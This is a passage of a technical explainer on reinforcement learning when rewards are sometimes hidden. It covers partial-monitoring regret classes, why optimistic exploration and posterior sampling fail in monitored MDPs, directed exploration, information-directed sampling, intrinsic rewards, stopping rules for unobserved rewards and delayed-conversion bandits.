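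In a hard game the learner has to limit how often it asks. If exactly half the mail is spam and c is 0.8, the two guesses are equally good, so a filter that keeps asking until it identifies the better one will never stop, and will lose 0.3 each time. Bartók and colleagues found that their method would have regret proportional to n in such cases, so they capped how often the algorithm may take an action purely for information. With the cap, regret grows like n^(2/3) at worst, and like √n when the outcomes stay in a favourable region.

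The Ask monitor also creates a hard game if the task has a single state and noisy rewards. Going LEFT and asking always earns 0.2 less than going LEFT without asking, so the best action never includes asking, but asking is the only way to get information. Moving the gap in the wall can also make a game hard. Suppose the chest and the snake swap places at random between rounds. The game is easy if the agent can look left while going UP, but hard if it can look left only while going RIGHT, because each look then earns it 10.1 less than going UP.

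### LEFT or UP: regret proportional to n

With no gap in the wall, the agent sees ⊥ for LEFT, 0.1 for UP and −10 for RIGHT, whether the chest or the snake is behind LEFT. For any v, the left side of the equation is therefore the same in both worlds, but the right side is −0.9 in one and 10.1 in the other. No v satisfies the equation in both worlds, so the game isn't globally observable.

The regret that follows is easy to calculate directly. Let p be the expected share of rounds in which the learner goes LEFT, and suppose that it otherwise goes UP. It may choose at random or change its habits over time. But it can only react to what it sees, and it sees the same things in both worlds, so p is the same in both. Its expected regret per round is then

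- 10.1p if the snake is there, because UP would have been better by 10.1 each time it went LEFT, and
- 0.9(1 − p) if the chest is there, because LEFT would have been better by 0.9 each time it went UP.

Raising p increases the first number and lowers the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.9/11, or about 0.082, where both are about 0.83. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least about 0.83 per round in one of the two worlds, or more than 820 after 1,000 rounds. Going RIGHT doesn't help, because the learner loses another 10.1 in either world each time it replaces a move UP with a move RIGHT.

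The bound is the same for any algorithm, any amount of computing power, and any n. A learner could do better only with information from outside the game, such as a limit on the reward for LEFT or a known link between LEFT and something it can observe.

### Two meanings of "hopeless"

Partial monitoring researchers call a game hopeless if its minimax regret grows in proportion to n. The word has a stronger meaning in the literature on Mon-MDPs, where Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a Mon-MDP hopeless if every policy is optimal under some reward function that the agent can't rule out.

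The choice between LEFT, UP and RIGHT is hopeless as a game, because a game is hopeless if the learner cannot resolve even one comparison between neighbours. The same choice is not hopeless as a Mon-MDP, because no candidate makes RIGHT optimal.

A spam filter that can't ask for labels is hopeless in both senses. It can guess "spam" or "not spam", but it gets no signal about whether it was right. If half the mail is spam, every policy has the same expected loss, so all are optimal. If all the mail is legitimate, a filter that guesses "spam" at rate p has a regret of p per email, and if all of it is spam, the regret is 1 − p. The larger of the two is at least 0.5.

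### Linear and contextual games

The four classes don't cover every problem with infinitely many outcomes. Lattimore showed in 2022 that, with finitely many actions, regret in such problems can grow roughly like n to any power between 1/2 and 1. Recent work recovers the four classes for linear partial monitoring, which assumes more structure. Each action has a known list of features, and its loss is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the learner doesn't know. The signals are weighted sums with the same weights, but they may use different features.

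This structure is one way to infer a reward that is never observed. Suppose a robot carries parcels, and the loss for carrying two together is the sum of their separate losses. If the robot has observed the loss for each parcel alone, it can add the two to get the loss for the pair. In general, it can learn the difference in loss between two actions if the difference in their features is a linear combination of the features it observes. A tabular Mon-MDP has no such structure. Kazemipour and colleagues allow a never-observable reward to take any value within its range, so however often the agent goes UP or RIGHT, it learns nothing about the reward for LEFT.

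Kirschner and colleagues proved in 2023 that the four classes also apply to linear games with finitely many actions and noisy signals, and that one algorithm, information-directed sampling, comes close to the best possible rate in every class. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) let an adversary choose the weights again each round. They obtained regret bounds of order √n for locally observable games and n^(2/3) for other globally observable games, and proved that regret is proportional to n in games that are not globally observable.

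Their bounds also show more clearly how the regret depends on the quality of the signals. In one of their examples, the learner sees a weighted average of the loss for its own action, with weight ε, and the average loss over all actions, with weight 1 − ε. Subtracting the signals for two actions cancels the average loss and leaves ε times the difference between their losses, so the learner has to multiply by 1/ε to recover that difference. The game counts as easy for any ε above zero, but if ε is 0.01, the learner has to multiply by 100, so two games in the same class can differ a great deal in practice.

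In a contextual game, the learner sees information before each round that affects the probabilities of the outcomes, such as the text of an email or a user's question. Balagopalan and colleagues note that the split between easy and hard games also applies to these games, with the same dependence on n. Their algorithms achieve these rates with a wide range of prediction models and without the heavy computation that the general method needs. In tests on a simulated labelling task and on choosing between two language models, their method did better than earlier ones.

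None of this helps with LEFT. Balagopalan and colleagues assume global observability from the outset because they don't consider trivial or hopeless games interesting for the design of algorithms. Di Gennaro and colleagues give algorithms only for easy and hard games. If the aim is to make regret grow more slowly than n, that is reasonable, since no algorithm can do so in a hopeless game. But policies with regret proportional to n can still differ widely:

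| Policy | Regret per round with the snake | Regret per round with the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Always RIGHT | 10.1 | 11 |
| Always LEFT | 10.1 | 0 |
| Always UP | 0 | 0.9 |
| LEFT 8.2% of the time, otherwise UP | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The classification does not distinguish between going RIGHT forever, which is a poor choice in both worlds, and going UP forever, which is best in one world and close to best in the other. In 2018 Lattimore and Szepesvári listed finding a definition of regret that separates such policies as an open question. Rustichini's original definition partly addresses this, because in hopeless games it compares the learner with a target the learner could reach. The last policy in the table has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but that is only one criterion. If avoiding the snake matters most, always going UP is better.

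## Why optimistic exploration fails when rewards are hidden

When an agent can see its rewards, there is a well-tested way to deal with an unfamiliar action: assume that it is good, and try it. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent gives each action a score,

R̂ + β/√N

where R̂ is the average reward it has seen from the action, N is the number of rewards it has seen, and β is a positive constant. It then takes the action with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The error of an average of N noisy observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so with a suitable β the score is very likely to be above the action's true mean.

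In the earlier example, gambling machine A pays 0.4 every time, and B pays 1 half of the time. Suppose that β is 1 and the agent has played each machine once, winning nothing from B. A then scores 1.4 and B scores 1, so the agent plays A. After three plays of A, its score falls to 0.4 + 1/√3 = 0.98, so the agent returns to B on its fifth play overall.

With a constant β, bad luck can still make the agent stop playing B permanently. If B pays nothing seven times in a row, its score is 1/√7 = 0.38, which is less than A pays. The standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule instead uses the bonus √(2 log n / N), where n is the total number of plays across all machines. Because log n keeps growing, the bonus of a machine the agent isn't playing slowly rises until the agent tries it again.

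Some optimistic methods have no explicit bonus. One starts every entry of the Q-table at a high value and lowers the entries with experience. Others, such as R-MAX and UCRL, keep a set of models that fit the data so far and plan with the one that predicts the highest return. All these methods work because either the action is as good as the agent assumed, or its disappointing reward lowers the estimate and the agent tries something else.

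### A bonus that never shrinks

LEFT always returns ⊥, so the agent never sees a disappointing reward from it, N stays at 0, and the bonus stays infinite. Capping the score at 1, the value of the chest, doesn't help. With β = 1, UP's score falls to 0.81 after two tries while LEFT's stays at 1, so from then on the agent always goes LEFT, even if the snake is there.

The agent could count attempts instead of observed rewards, which would make the bonus shrink with each attempt, but the bonus would no longer measure what the agent knows. After a thousand attempts at LEFT, R̂ is still the initial value the programmer chose, yet the formula gives it the same small bonus as an average of a thousand observations. Counting attempts can also use up the bonus while a reward is only temporarily hidden. If a robot tries a new way of stacking plates a hundred times while its owner is out, it uses up most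 of the bonus for that method without learning whether the owner likes it.

The robot can avoid this waste by keeping a separate count for each joint state and action, so that stacking plates in front of the owner still has its full bonus. Separate counts aren't enough if the robot is penalized for being watched.

### A corridor with two coins

In their paper on exploration, Parisi and colleagues illustrate this problem with an agent in a corridor. The agent starts in the second cell from the left and can move left or right. The leftmost cell holds a small coin, the rightmost cell holds a large one, and the cells in between give a reward of zero. The agent can push a button to turn monitoring on, but doing so gives it a negative reward. With monitoring off, the agent still earns the reward for a coin but sees ⊥ instead of the reward's value. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the best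 policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

The drawing has no numbers, so suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, as in the paper's experiments, and γ is 0.99. The left coin is one step away and the right coin is five steps away. Pushing the button takes one step and gives a reward of −0.2, and the episode ends when the agent takes a coin. The agent knows all this except the coins' values, and because it is optimistic, it assumes each is worth 1.

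| Plan | Return the optimist expects | True return | What the agent would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left coin | 1 | 0.1 | ⊥ |
| Right coin | 0.96 | 0.96 | ⊥ |
| Button, then left coin | 0.79 | −0.10 | 0.1 |
| Button, then right coin | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The agent takes the left coin because it is closer. It sees ⊥, so its estimates don't change and it takes the left coin again in every later episode. If it pushed the button once and took the left coin, it would see 0.1 and walk right from then on. It would lose about 0.2 once and gain 0.86 in every later episode.

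A reward model doesn't break the loop, since its reward estimate for the left coin can only improve when the agent sees that coin's reward. Parisi and colleagues call this a vicious cycle because the agent has to explore to correct its reward model, but chooses where to explore using values from the uncorrected model.

Optimistic exploration fails even when the rewards in the empty cells indicate which way to go. In a second version of the corridor, each empty cell has a negative reward proportional to its distance from the large coin, and the agent always sees these rewards. The penalties shrink with every step to the right, but the optimistic agent compares total rewards over whole trips. If the penalty is 0.01 for each cell of distance, the walk to the right crosses cells worth −0.04, −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, while the left coin is in the adjacent cell. Both coins still look equally good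 to the agent, and the left one now has the further advantage of ending the penalties sooner.

The same thing happens whenever observing a reward carries a penalty. With the Ask monitor, an optimistic agent that knows the penalty will never ask, because it always scores a move with asking lower than the same move without asking. Parisi and colleagues credit earlier versions of this argument to Lattimore and Szepesvári, who made it for bandits in 2017, and to work on active reinforcement learning.

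### Posterior sampling has the same blind spot

The main alternative to optimism is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. The agent starts with a probability for each way the world might be and updates these probabilities as it observes more. To act, it draws one world at random according to the current probabilities and does whatever would be best in that world. Its chance of taking an action is therefore about equal to the probability it assigns to that action being best. In ordinary MDPs this can be far more efficient than UCRL, although it depends on choosing good starting probabilities.

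Suppose the agent in the corridor considers two worlds equally likely, one with the large coin on the right and one with it on the left. In either world, an agent that knew where the large coin was would go straight to it, so no draw leads to the button. The agent goes left in half of the episodes and right in the other half. It sees ⊥ each time, which is equally likely in both worlds, so the probabilities stay at one half. If the large coin is on the right, the agent's average return is 0.53 per episode, better than the optimist's 0.1, but it never improves.

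Optimistic exploration can fail even when every reward is observed. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a bandit in which one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A further action, number 0, gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. This reward is never more than 0.5, but it identifies the winning action immediately. UCB and posterior sampling never take action 0 because it can't be the best. With K = 100, they rule out the other actions one at a time and lose about 50 in reward on average before they find the winner. Taking action 0 first loses less than 1.

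Neither method gives an agent a reason to take an action that is certainly not the best. An agent can have such a reason if it ignores its reward estimates when deciding where to explore, or if it assigns a value to information.

### Directed exploration

Parisi and colleagues took the first route in 2024. Their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation (Directed-E²), counts its visits N(s, a) to each pair of joint state s and joint action a. At each step t, it does the following.

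1. It picks the pair with the lowest count as its goal. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent sticks with one goal until it gets there.
2. It computes log t / N(goal).
3. If the result is above a threshold, the agent takes a step towards the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value in its Q-table.

To choose actions that bring it closer to a goal, the agent uses a version of the successor representation, which predicts how often the agent will visit a given place. For each possible goal, it keeps a table of the expected discounted number of visits to that goal. It learns the table by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for being at the goal and 0 otherwise. Since earlier visits count for more, the action with the highest entry is usually the one that gets the agent there fastest. In a random environment it may not be, because discounting gives little weight to the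 occasional very long trip.

The agent generates the artificial reward itself, so that reward is never hidden (⊥). In the corridor, "take the left coin with monitoring on" is one of the state-action pairs the agent counts. Eventually this pair has the lowest count, and the agent pushes the monitoring button to reach it, even if that action has a low Q-value.

The method needs a lot of memory. A 6×6 grid with five moves and the choice of asking or not has 360 state-action pairs. The agent keeps a table of 360 entries for each pair, or 129,600 entries in all.

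#### Why it converges

Parisi and colleagues proved that the agent visits every pair infinitely often but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. The proof requires a limit D on the average number of steps to reach any goal from anywhere. Such a limit exists if the agent can reach every joint state from every other and makes some random moves on the way to its goal.

The agent only sets out for a pair if it has visited that pair fewer than log t / threshold times. By step t it has therefore started at most log t / threshold + 1 trips to each pair, and each takes at most D steps on average. The total number of exploring steps is at most

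(number of pairs) × D × (log t / threshold + 1).

The bound on exploring steps grows only with log t, where t is the total number of steps. With 24 pairs, trips of up to 20 steps and a threshold of 0.01, the bound is about 660,000 exploring steps in the first million steps and 1 million in the first billion.

For the Q-table to converge to the right values too, the monitor must meet the conditions that the earlier proof set for the reward model. A monitor that never shows the reward for LEFT doesn't meet them. In the three-armed bandit, the threshold of 0.01 would make the agent go LEFT and RIGHT about 1,400 times each in its first million steps, but the agent would learn nothing about LEFT's reward.

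#### The 2024 experiments

The researchers tested the algorithm in eight small environments, most of which have a coin worth 1 and a distracting coin worth 0.1.

| Environment | Size | Difficulty | Training steps with visible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 6×6 | No rewards on the way to the large coin | 5,000 |
| Loop | 3×3 | A one-way loop that wastes time | 5,000 |
| Hazard | 4×4 | Cells with a reward of −10, and quicksand | 10,000 |
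| One-Way | 3×4 | Small penalties on the only path to the large coin | 10,000 |
| Corridor | 20 cells | A long walk | 30,000 |
| Two-Room | 2×11 | The small coin is in one room and the large one in the other | 5,000 |
| Two-Room | 3×5 | Quicksand can stop the agent from changing rooms | 10,000 |
| River Swim | 6 cells | A current pushes the agent away from the larger reward | 20,000 |

The experiments tested each environment with full visibility and with versions of five monitors described earlier: Semi-Random, Ask, Button, N-Supporters (with four supporters) and Level-Up. Training ran longer for harder monitors, up to 600,000 steps for Corridor with Level-Up. Each combination had 100 runs.

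The five rival methods were pure optimism, UCB, random exploration, a small extra reward for rarely visited pairs, and a variant of UCB that uses long-term visit counts. All six methods had the same kind of reward model. The rivals started with high values in the Q-table and Directed-E² with low ones, which could have given Directed-E² an unfair advantage. But when the researchers also tried low starting values with four of the rivals, those four did much worse because they often settled for the small coin.

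When rewards were visible and the environment had no randomness, pure optimism was the best method, as theory predicts. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random was enough to make it settle on worse policies. In River Swim, it failed even with every reward visible because of the random current. Directed-E² was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors, though its lead in River Swim wasn't statistically significant.

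The counts of observed rewards support the explanation. In Empty with the Ask monitor, Directed-E² observed about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps. This is about what we would expect if it visited all state-action pairs equally, since half of them include asking. With four supporters, it observed about 12,500 in 50,000 steps, or a quarter. The other algorithms observed far fewer when observing carried a penalty. In one run of River Swim with Button, Directed-E² visited every pair between 374 and 3,425 times, while the other algorithms never visited some pairs with monitoring on.

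The researchers got these results by pausing training at regular intervals and testing the policy in the Q-table, so the results exclude the rewards the agent earned while learning. During training, Directed-E² never began exploiting. By step 40,000, a threshold of 0.01 requires about 1,060 visits to every state-action pair, and the least-visited pair in River Swim had 374. The agent also visits useless pairs as often as useful ones, including the cells in Hazard with a reward of −10. Parisi and colleagues suggested that a later version could seek the rewards it had observed least instead of the pairs it had visited least. In 2025, Kazemipour and colleagues' own algorithm outperformed Directed-E².

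### Weighing regret against information

Information-directed sampling, the method that Russo and Van Roy proposed, takes the second route. The agent starts with a probability for each possible world, as in posterior sampling. For every way of mixing its actions, it works out two numbers: the expected regret Δ, and the expected information gain g, which is the amount by which the next observation will reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. It measures this uncertainty in bits, so that a choice between two equally likely candidates is 1 bit. It then picks the mix that minimizes

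Δ² / g.

The corridor fits this scheme if we count each of the four plans as one action. Suppose again that the large coin is equally likely to be on either side.

| Plan | Expected regret | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Left coin | 0.43 | 0 bits |
| Right coin | 0.45 | 0 bits |
| Button, then left coin | 0.64 | 1 bit |
| Button, then right coin | 0.66 | 1 bit |

Pushing the button and taking the left coin has a ratio of 0.64² / 1, or about 0.40. Doing this half the time and taking the left coin unmonitored the other half has a ratio of 0.57. The agent therefore pushes the button in the first episode, learns where the large coin is, and never pushes the button again.

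The agent seeks information less often when getting it adds more regret. Suppose LEFT is equally likely to hold the chest or the snake, and the agent can ask to see the reward at a penalty of 0.2. Going LEFT and asking has an expected regret of 5.25, compared with 0.45 for going UP. The ratio is lowest when the agent goes LEFT and asks with a probability of 0.094, and goes UP otherwise, until it has its answer. Until then, its expected regret is 0.9 per step, twice that of always going UP. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) proved in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* that, by the agent's estimates, the mix never has more than twice the regret of the safest-looking action. Their version uses confidence intervals instead of starting probabilities, so it doesn't need a prior.

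The ratio gives a bound on regret. If it is never above some number Ψ, the regret at each step is at most √(Ψg), where g is the information gained at that step. Over n steps, the total regret is at most √(nΨG), where G is the total information gained. The agent can't gain more information than it lacked at the start, which is at most 10 bits for 1,000 actions, so regret grows no faster than √n. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) describes the method's guarantees as often much better than the worst-case bounds for optimism and posterior sampling.

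Information-directed sampling also values observations that are too weak to change the next decision on their own. Suppose that a safe machine pays 1 with probability 0.5, and that a second machine pays 1 with a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25, with a 20 per cent chance that the higher figure is correct. A single win on the second machine raises its expected payoff to only 0.46, so no single play could change the agent's choice. The knowledge gradient, which values an observation only by how much it would improve the next decision, therefore never tries the second machine. Information-directed sampling does try it, because each play reduces the uncertainty a little.

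#### When there is nothing to gain

If LEFT can never be observed and the agent already knows the rewards for UP and RIGHT, g is zero for every mix, so the formula divides by zero. In their 2023 survey, Kirschner and colleagues count 0/0 as 0, so an agent that knows which action is best will take it. But if every action might be wrong, the ratio is infinite for all of them and the formula doesn't pick one. They avoid this case by assuming that at least one action is informative.

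In a related problem, a company serves some customers who fill in surveys and others who never do. With a customer who gives no feedback, the only sensible choice is whatever looks best on current estimates, and the company can explore with the others. An agent facing LEFT can also act on its current estimates, but no feedback from elsewhere will ever correct them, so its decision depends entirely on its initial belief. If it starts out thinking the chest and the snake are equally likely, LEFT has an expected reward of −4.5 and the agent goes UP forever. If it starts out more than 92 per cent sure of the chest, it goes LEFT forever.

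When there is something to learn, the obstacle is computation. The method looks only one action ahead, which worked in the corridor because a whole trip counted as one action. If each step is a separate action, a 20-step trip with two possible moves at each step can go more than a million ways. Parisi and colleagues note that tracking beliefs about an MDP can be intractable even in small problems.

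### Rewards for novelty and surprise

A simpler way to make an agent explore is to give it an intrinsic reward, an extra reward that the agent calculates for itself, for example for reaching a rarely visited state or for seeing something it failed to predict. This reward propagates through the Q-table like any other, so the agent will also take many steps to reach it. Because it is never hidden, it seems ideal for Mon-MDPs.

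One of the competing algorithms in the 2024 benchmark worked this way, with an intrinsic reward of 0.01/√N for each visit to a pair. It often learned a worse policy when there was a penalty for observing rewards. This may be partly because a first visit earned it 0.01, while asking to see a reward carried a penalty of 0.2. Raising the intrinsic reward is also risky. Parisi and colleagues point out that the agent may explore for too long if the intrinsic reward outweighs the real one, and may stop too soon if the intrinsic reward fades too quickly.

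Novelty and surprise also may not be worth seeking at all. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) examines what an agent would do if it perfectly maximized rewards for them. The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display switches off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent knows exactly how these are generated, so it can't learn anything from the display. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

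Viteri and colleagues judge which mode explores better by asking whether the record from one could be used to imitate the record from the other. An agent that inspected can imitate play by copying the alarm signals and generating random digits and colours. An agent that played can't imitate inspection, because any period of silence fits both a late alarm and no alarm, so in the worst case it can do no better than chance. Inspection is therefore strictly better, but several intrinsic rewards are higher for play.

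| What the intrinsic reward pays for | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Observations the agent has rarely seen | Skips inspection, over any period of 64 steps or more |
| Observations the agent finds hard to predict | Skips inspection, for any discount factor |
| Control over future observations | Skips inspection, for any discount factor |
| Change in beliefs, measured as information gained | Inspects, for any discount factor |

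The display keeps producing unpredictable digits, so a reward for surprise never runs out. Better learning doesn't help, because the agent already models the display's randomness perfectly. A reward for information gained avoids this problem, because a random digit doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the alarm.

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs can also fail. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one after the other and never the fourth. Two rewards that measure how far beliefs move at each step favour the second option, because several small movements add up to more than one large one. Information gain favours the first option, but in the alarm example it gives both modes the same total of 2 bits if the agent adds up its gains forever without discounting. This is because an agent that listens long enough becomes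 almost certain whether the alarm will ring.

For problems with finitely many possible worlds, each with a non-zero starting probability, Viteri and colleagues proved that total information gain is always higher for a strictly better way of exploring. They also constructed a score, based directly on how well one record can imitate others, that ranks strictly better exploration higher for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can calculate such a score. They tested short-horizon versions of it on 22 small problems. One version had a lower error than a standard belief-based reward on 18 problems, tied on two and had a higher error on two. This is weak evidence because they designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins. The study also didn't train any agents, so it shows which behaviour each reward favours but not how well a trained agent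 would do.

Unlike the display, LEFT is easy to predict, because it always returns ⊥. After the first few ⊥s, the agent can't yet be sure that LEFT will never show a reward, so trying it again still has some value. Once the agent is sure, neither surprise nor information gain gives it a reason to choose LEFT again.

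## How many unanswered attempts are enough

A run of ⊥s from LEFT is evidence that the observation probability is low, because a reward that appears often would probably have appeared by now. If each attempt reveals the reward with probability μ, independently of the others, the chance of n ⊥s in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ. When μ is 5 per cent, about half of agents observe a reward within 14 attempts, but about one in twenty still has not observed one after 59.

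### The highest probability that fits the record

The agent can work backwards from the ⊥s to μ. It first decides how unlikely a run of ⊥s it will put down to bad luck. If it writes this limit as e^(−β), then β = ln 20 sets it at one in twenty. A value of μ stays plausible as long as

(1 − μ)ⁿ ≥ e^(−β).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1/(1 − μ)) ≤ β, and solving for μ gives

μ ≤ 1 − e^(−β/n).

Kazemipour and colleagues use this bound to decide how much a further attempt is worth. They get it from KL-UCB, a general method for putting an upper limit on an unknown probability. KL-UCB uses relative entropy, which measures how badly a candidate probability μ fits an observed frequency. When the observed frequency is zero, the relative entropy is ln(1/(1 − μ)), and the method reduces to the formula above.

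| Attempts, all ⊥ | Upper bound on μ with β = ln 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

After the first few attempts, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many attempts. The bound never reaches zero, so no finite number of ⊥s can prove that a reward is unobservable. If LEFT's reward were observed once in a thousand attempts on average, 74 per cent of agents would not observe it in their first 300.

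The agent can check the bound after every attempt without adding to its risk of error. The bound can drop below the true μ only after an unbroken run of ⊥s whose probability is at most e^(−β). Testing many actions does add to the risk. In the 6×6 grid with 360 state-action pairs, keeping the chance of any mistake to at most one in twenty requires β = ln 7,200. Bringing the bound under 5 per cent then takes 174 attempts at each pair instead of 59.

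Only attempts that could have revealed the reward count towards n. If the robot washes 59 plates with the camera off, it learns nothing about what the camera would show. The attempts must also be independent. If a loose wire has disabled the camera and the monitor's state doesn't include the wire, all 59 attempts fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one attempt would.

### The probability that the reward is observable

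The bound rules out values of μ, but it doesn't give the probability that LEFT is observable at all. To calculate that, the agent needs a starting belief. Suppose it thinks at the outset that LEFT is equally likely to show its reward on 5 per cent of attempts or never. An unobservable reward always produces ⊥, so by Bayes' rule the probability that LEFT is observable after n ⊥s is

0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 1).

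After 59 unanswered attempts, the probability that LEFT is observable is about 4.6 per cent. An agent that started out 90 per cent sure that LEFT was observable would still put the probability at 30 per cent, and would need another 43 unanswered attempts to bring it down to 4.6 per cent.

The agent may not know what the observation probability μ would be if LEFT's reward were observable. If it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of n ⊥s from an observable reward is 1/(n + 1). With even starting odds, the probability that LEFT is observable is then 1.6 per cent after 59 attempts. This is lower than for an agent that assumes μ is 5 per cent, because most values between 0 and 1 are well above 5 per cent, and 59 ⊥s make those very unlikely. After 300 attempts, the agent that assumes 5 per cent puts the probability at about one in five million, while the agent that considers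 every value still puts it at 0.3 per cent, because very small values of μ remain plausible.

### What the attempts cost

If LEFT hides the snake, the agent loses 590 in reward over 59 attempts and 3,000 over 300, but none of this loss appears in its record. If it has to ask for each reward at a penalty of 0.2, it sees a total penalty of 11.8 over 59 attempts, which is 2 per cent of the 590 it lost. If LEFT hides the chest, the agent gains 59 in reward over 59 attempts, and its record is identical to the one it would have if LEFT hid the snake.

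The agent therefore has to set a limit using what it believes about LEFT, rather than wait for its losses to add up. A limit based only on confidence, such as stopping when the bound falls below 5 per cent, ignores whether the attempts lose 590 or nothing.

### Giving up as a stopping problem

In an optimal stopping problem, a decision-maker chooses after each step whether to stop or continue a process that uses resources but may still succeed. Kazemipour and colleagues observe that deciding when to stop looking for a reward is essentially such a problem, and they leave a better solution to future work.

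For the three arms, a solution is easy to calculate. Let c be the probability that LEFT hides the chest, and q the agent's current probability that LEFT is observable at 5 per cent a try. Going LEFT once more instead of UP costs 10.1(1 − c) − 0.9c on average. The attempt reveals the reward with probability 0.05q. If it reveals the snake, the agent goes UP from then on, as it would have done after giving up. If it reveals the chest, the agent gains 0.9 at every later step, for a discounted total of V = 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Another attempt is therefore worthwhile as long as

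0.05 × q × c × V > 10.1(1 − c) − 0.9c.

Each ⊥ lowers q and changes nothing else, so once an attempt is not worth making, no later attempt will be either. The agent should therefore stop permanently the first time the inequality fails. The table starts from q = 0.5.

| Probability of the chest | γ | Average cost of an attempt | Gives up after | Probability that LEFT is observable at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
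| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0 attempts | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 4.6 | 27 attempts | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 58 attempts | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 104 attempts | 0.5% |

In the top row, the agent shouldn't try LEFT even once. In the row below, it values the future more and makes 27 attempts, then stops although there is still one chance in five that LEFT is observable. No single confidence level would produce all four stopping points. (The sum also assumes that meeting the snake costs 10 and leaves the agent free to carry on.)

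The weak point is c, which the ⊥s never change, so the answer depends on what the agent believed about the chest before it started. An agent that assumes the worst about anything it hasn't seen will set c to zero and never try LEFT.

Kazemipour and colleagues tested such an agent in Bottleneck, their grid task. The agent assumed the lowest possible reward wherever it had not yet seen one, and had no separate incentive to look for hidden rewards. When the monitor always worked, the agent did as well as their full algorithm, since one attempt is then enough to show whether a reward can be seen. But the agent failed when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time, because it gave up on rewards it would have seen with more attempts.

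### Learning time grows as 1/ρ

When rewards are noisy, the agent needs to observe each one many times, and each observation takes 1/ρ attempts on average, where ρ is the observation probability. If ρ is 5 per cent, that is an average of 20 attempts per observation.

No algorithm can avoid this factor. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, studied how many trials a learner needs to find an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. As Kazemipour and colleagues state their result for k arms, any method that always meets this standard needs, on some bandit, an expected number of trials of at least

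c₁ (k/ε²) ln(c₂/δ),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The 1/ε² arises in the same way as the number of tastings the apple seller needed. Kazemipour and colleagues then let each trial show its reward only with probability ρ, and the minimum becomes

c₁ (k/(ρε²)) ln(c₂/δ).

Their printed proof omits the weights ρ and 1 − ρ at one step, but a short argument gives the same result. A learner in an ordinary bandit could imitate a learner that sometimes gets ⊥ by flipping a biased coin to decide when to insert a ⊥. The ⊥s therefore carry no information about the rewards, so the learner must still see at least as many rewards as Mannor and Tsitsiklis require. Since only a share ρ of trials shows a reward, it needs at least 1/ρ times as many trials.

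A bandit is a special case of a Mon-MDP, so an algorithm for Mon-MDPs can't avoid the factor in general either. The bound applies to rewards that are sometimes observed, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. This is another reason for the agent to stop trying at some point. It can't tell a reward that would take a million attempts to learn from one it will never learn.

### When a result may only be late

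When a reward in a Mon-MDP is recorded as ⊥, it is never revealed later, but in many practical problems it might be. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) considers online advertising, where the advertiser learns of a sale when it happens but nobody reports a decision not to buy. Until a sale happens, the advertiser can't tell whether the person has decided against buying or may still buy. The paper cites an analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35 per cent of sales came within an hour of the advert and about 13 per cent came more than two weeks after it.

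Their remedy is to weight each attempt by the chance that its result would have arrived by now. Suppose an advertiser showed an advert 100 times two weeks ago and 50 times an hour ago, and has seen 5 sales. Dividing 5 by 150 gives a rate of 3.3 per cent, which is too low because some sales are still to come. If 87 per cent of sales arrive within two weeks and 35 per cent within an hour, the corrected count is 100 × 0.87 + 50 × 0.35 = 104.5, which gives a rate of 4.8 per cent.

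The same correction applies to the agent's belief about whether LEFT is observable. If results from LEFT came with these delays, 59 unanswered attempts made an hour ago would leave a 26 per cent probability that LEFT is observable, instead of 4.6 per cent. If no results arrived in the next two weeks, the probability would fall to 6.8 per cent.

#### Choosing a cutoff

A system often stops waiting for a result after some number of steps m, for instance because it can no longer trace a sale to an advert. Let τ be the share of results that arrive by then. The main term in the regret bound for Vernade and colleagues' corrected UCB rule is proportional to 1/τ, so stopping after an hour would multiply it by 2.9, and stopping after two weeks by 1.15. These factors apply if regret counts only the sales that arrive in time. If it also counts late sales, as a Mon-MDP counts hidden rewards, the same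 analysis gives 1/τ², and the factors become 8.2 and 1.3.

A later cutoff loses fewer results but makes the learner wait longer. In the paper's analysis, the rest of the regret bound grows in proportion to the cutoff m, so a sensible choice is the earliest cutoff that leaves out only a small share of results. The simplest policy ignores every attempt younger than m, while the corrected rule learns from early results as they come in. In simulations with an average delay of 500 steps and a cutoff of 1,000, the simplest policy's regret grew linearly at first and took many more rounds to match the growth rate of the corrected rule's regret.

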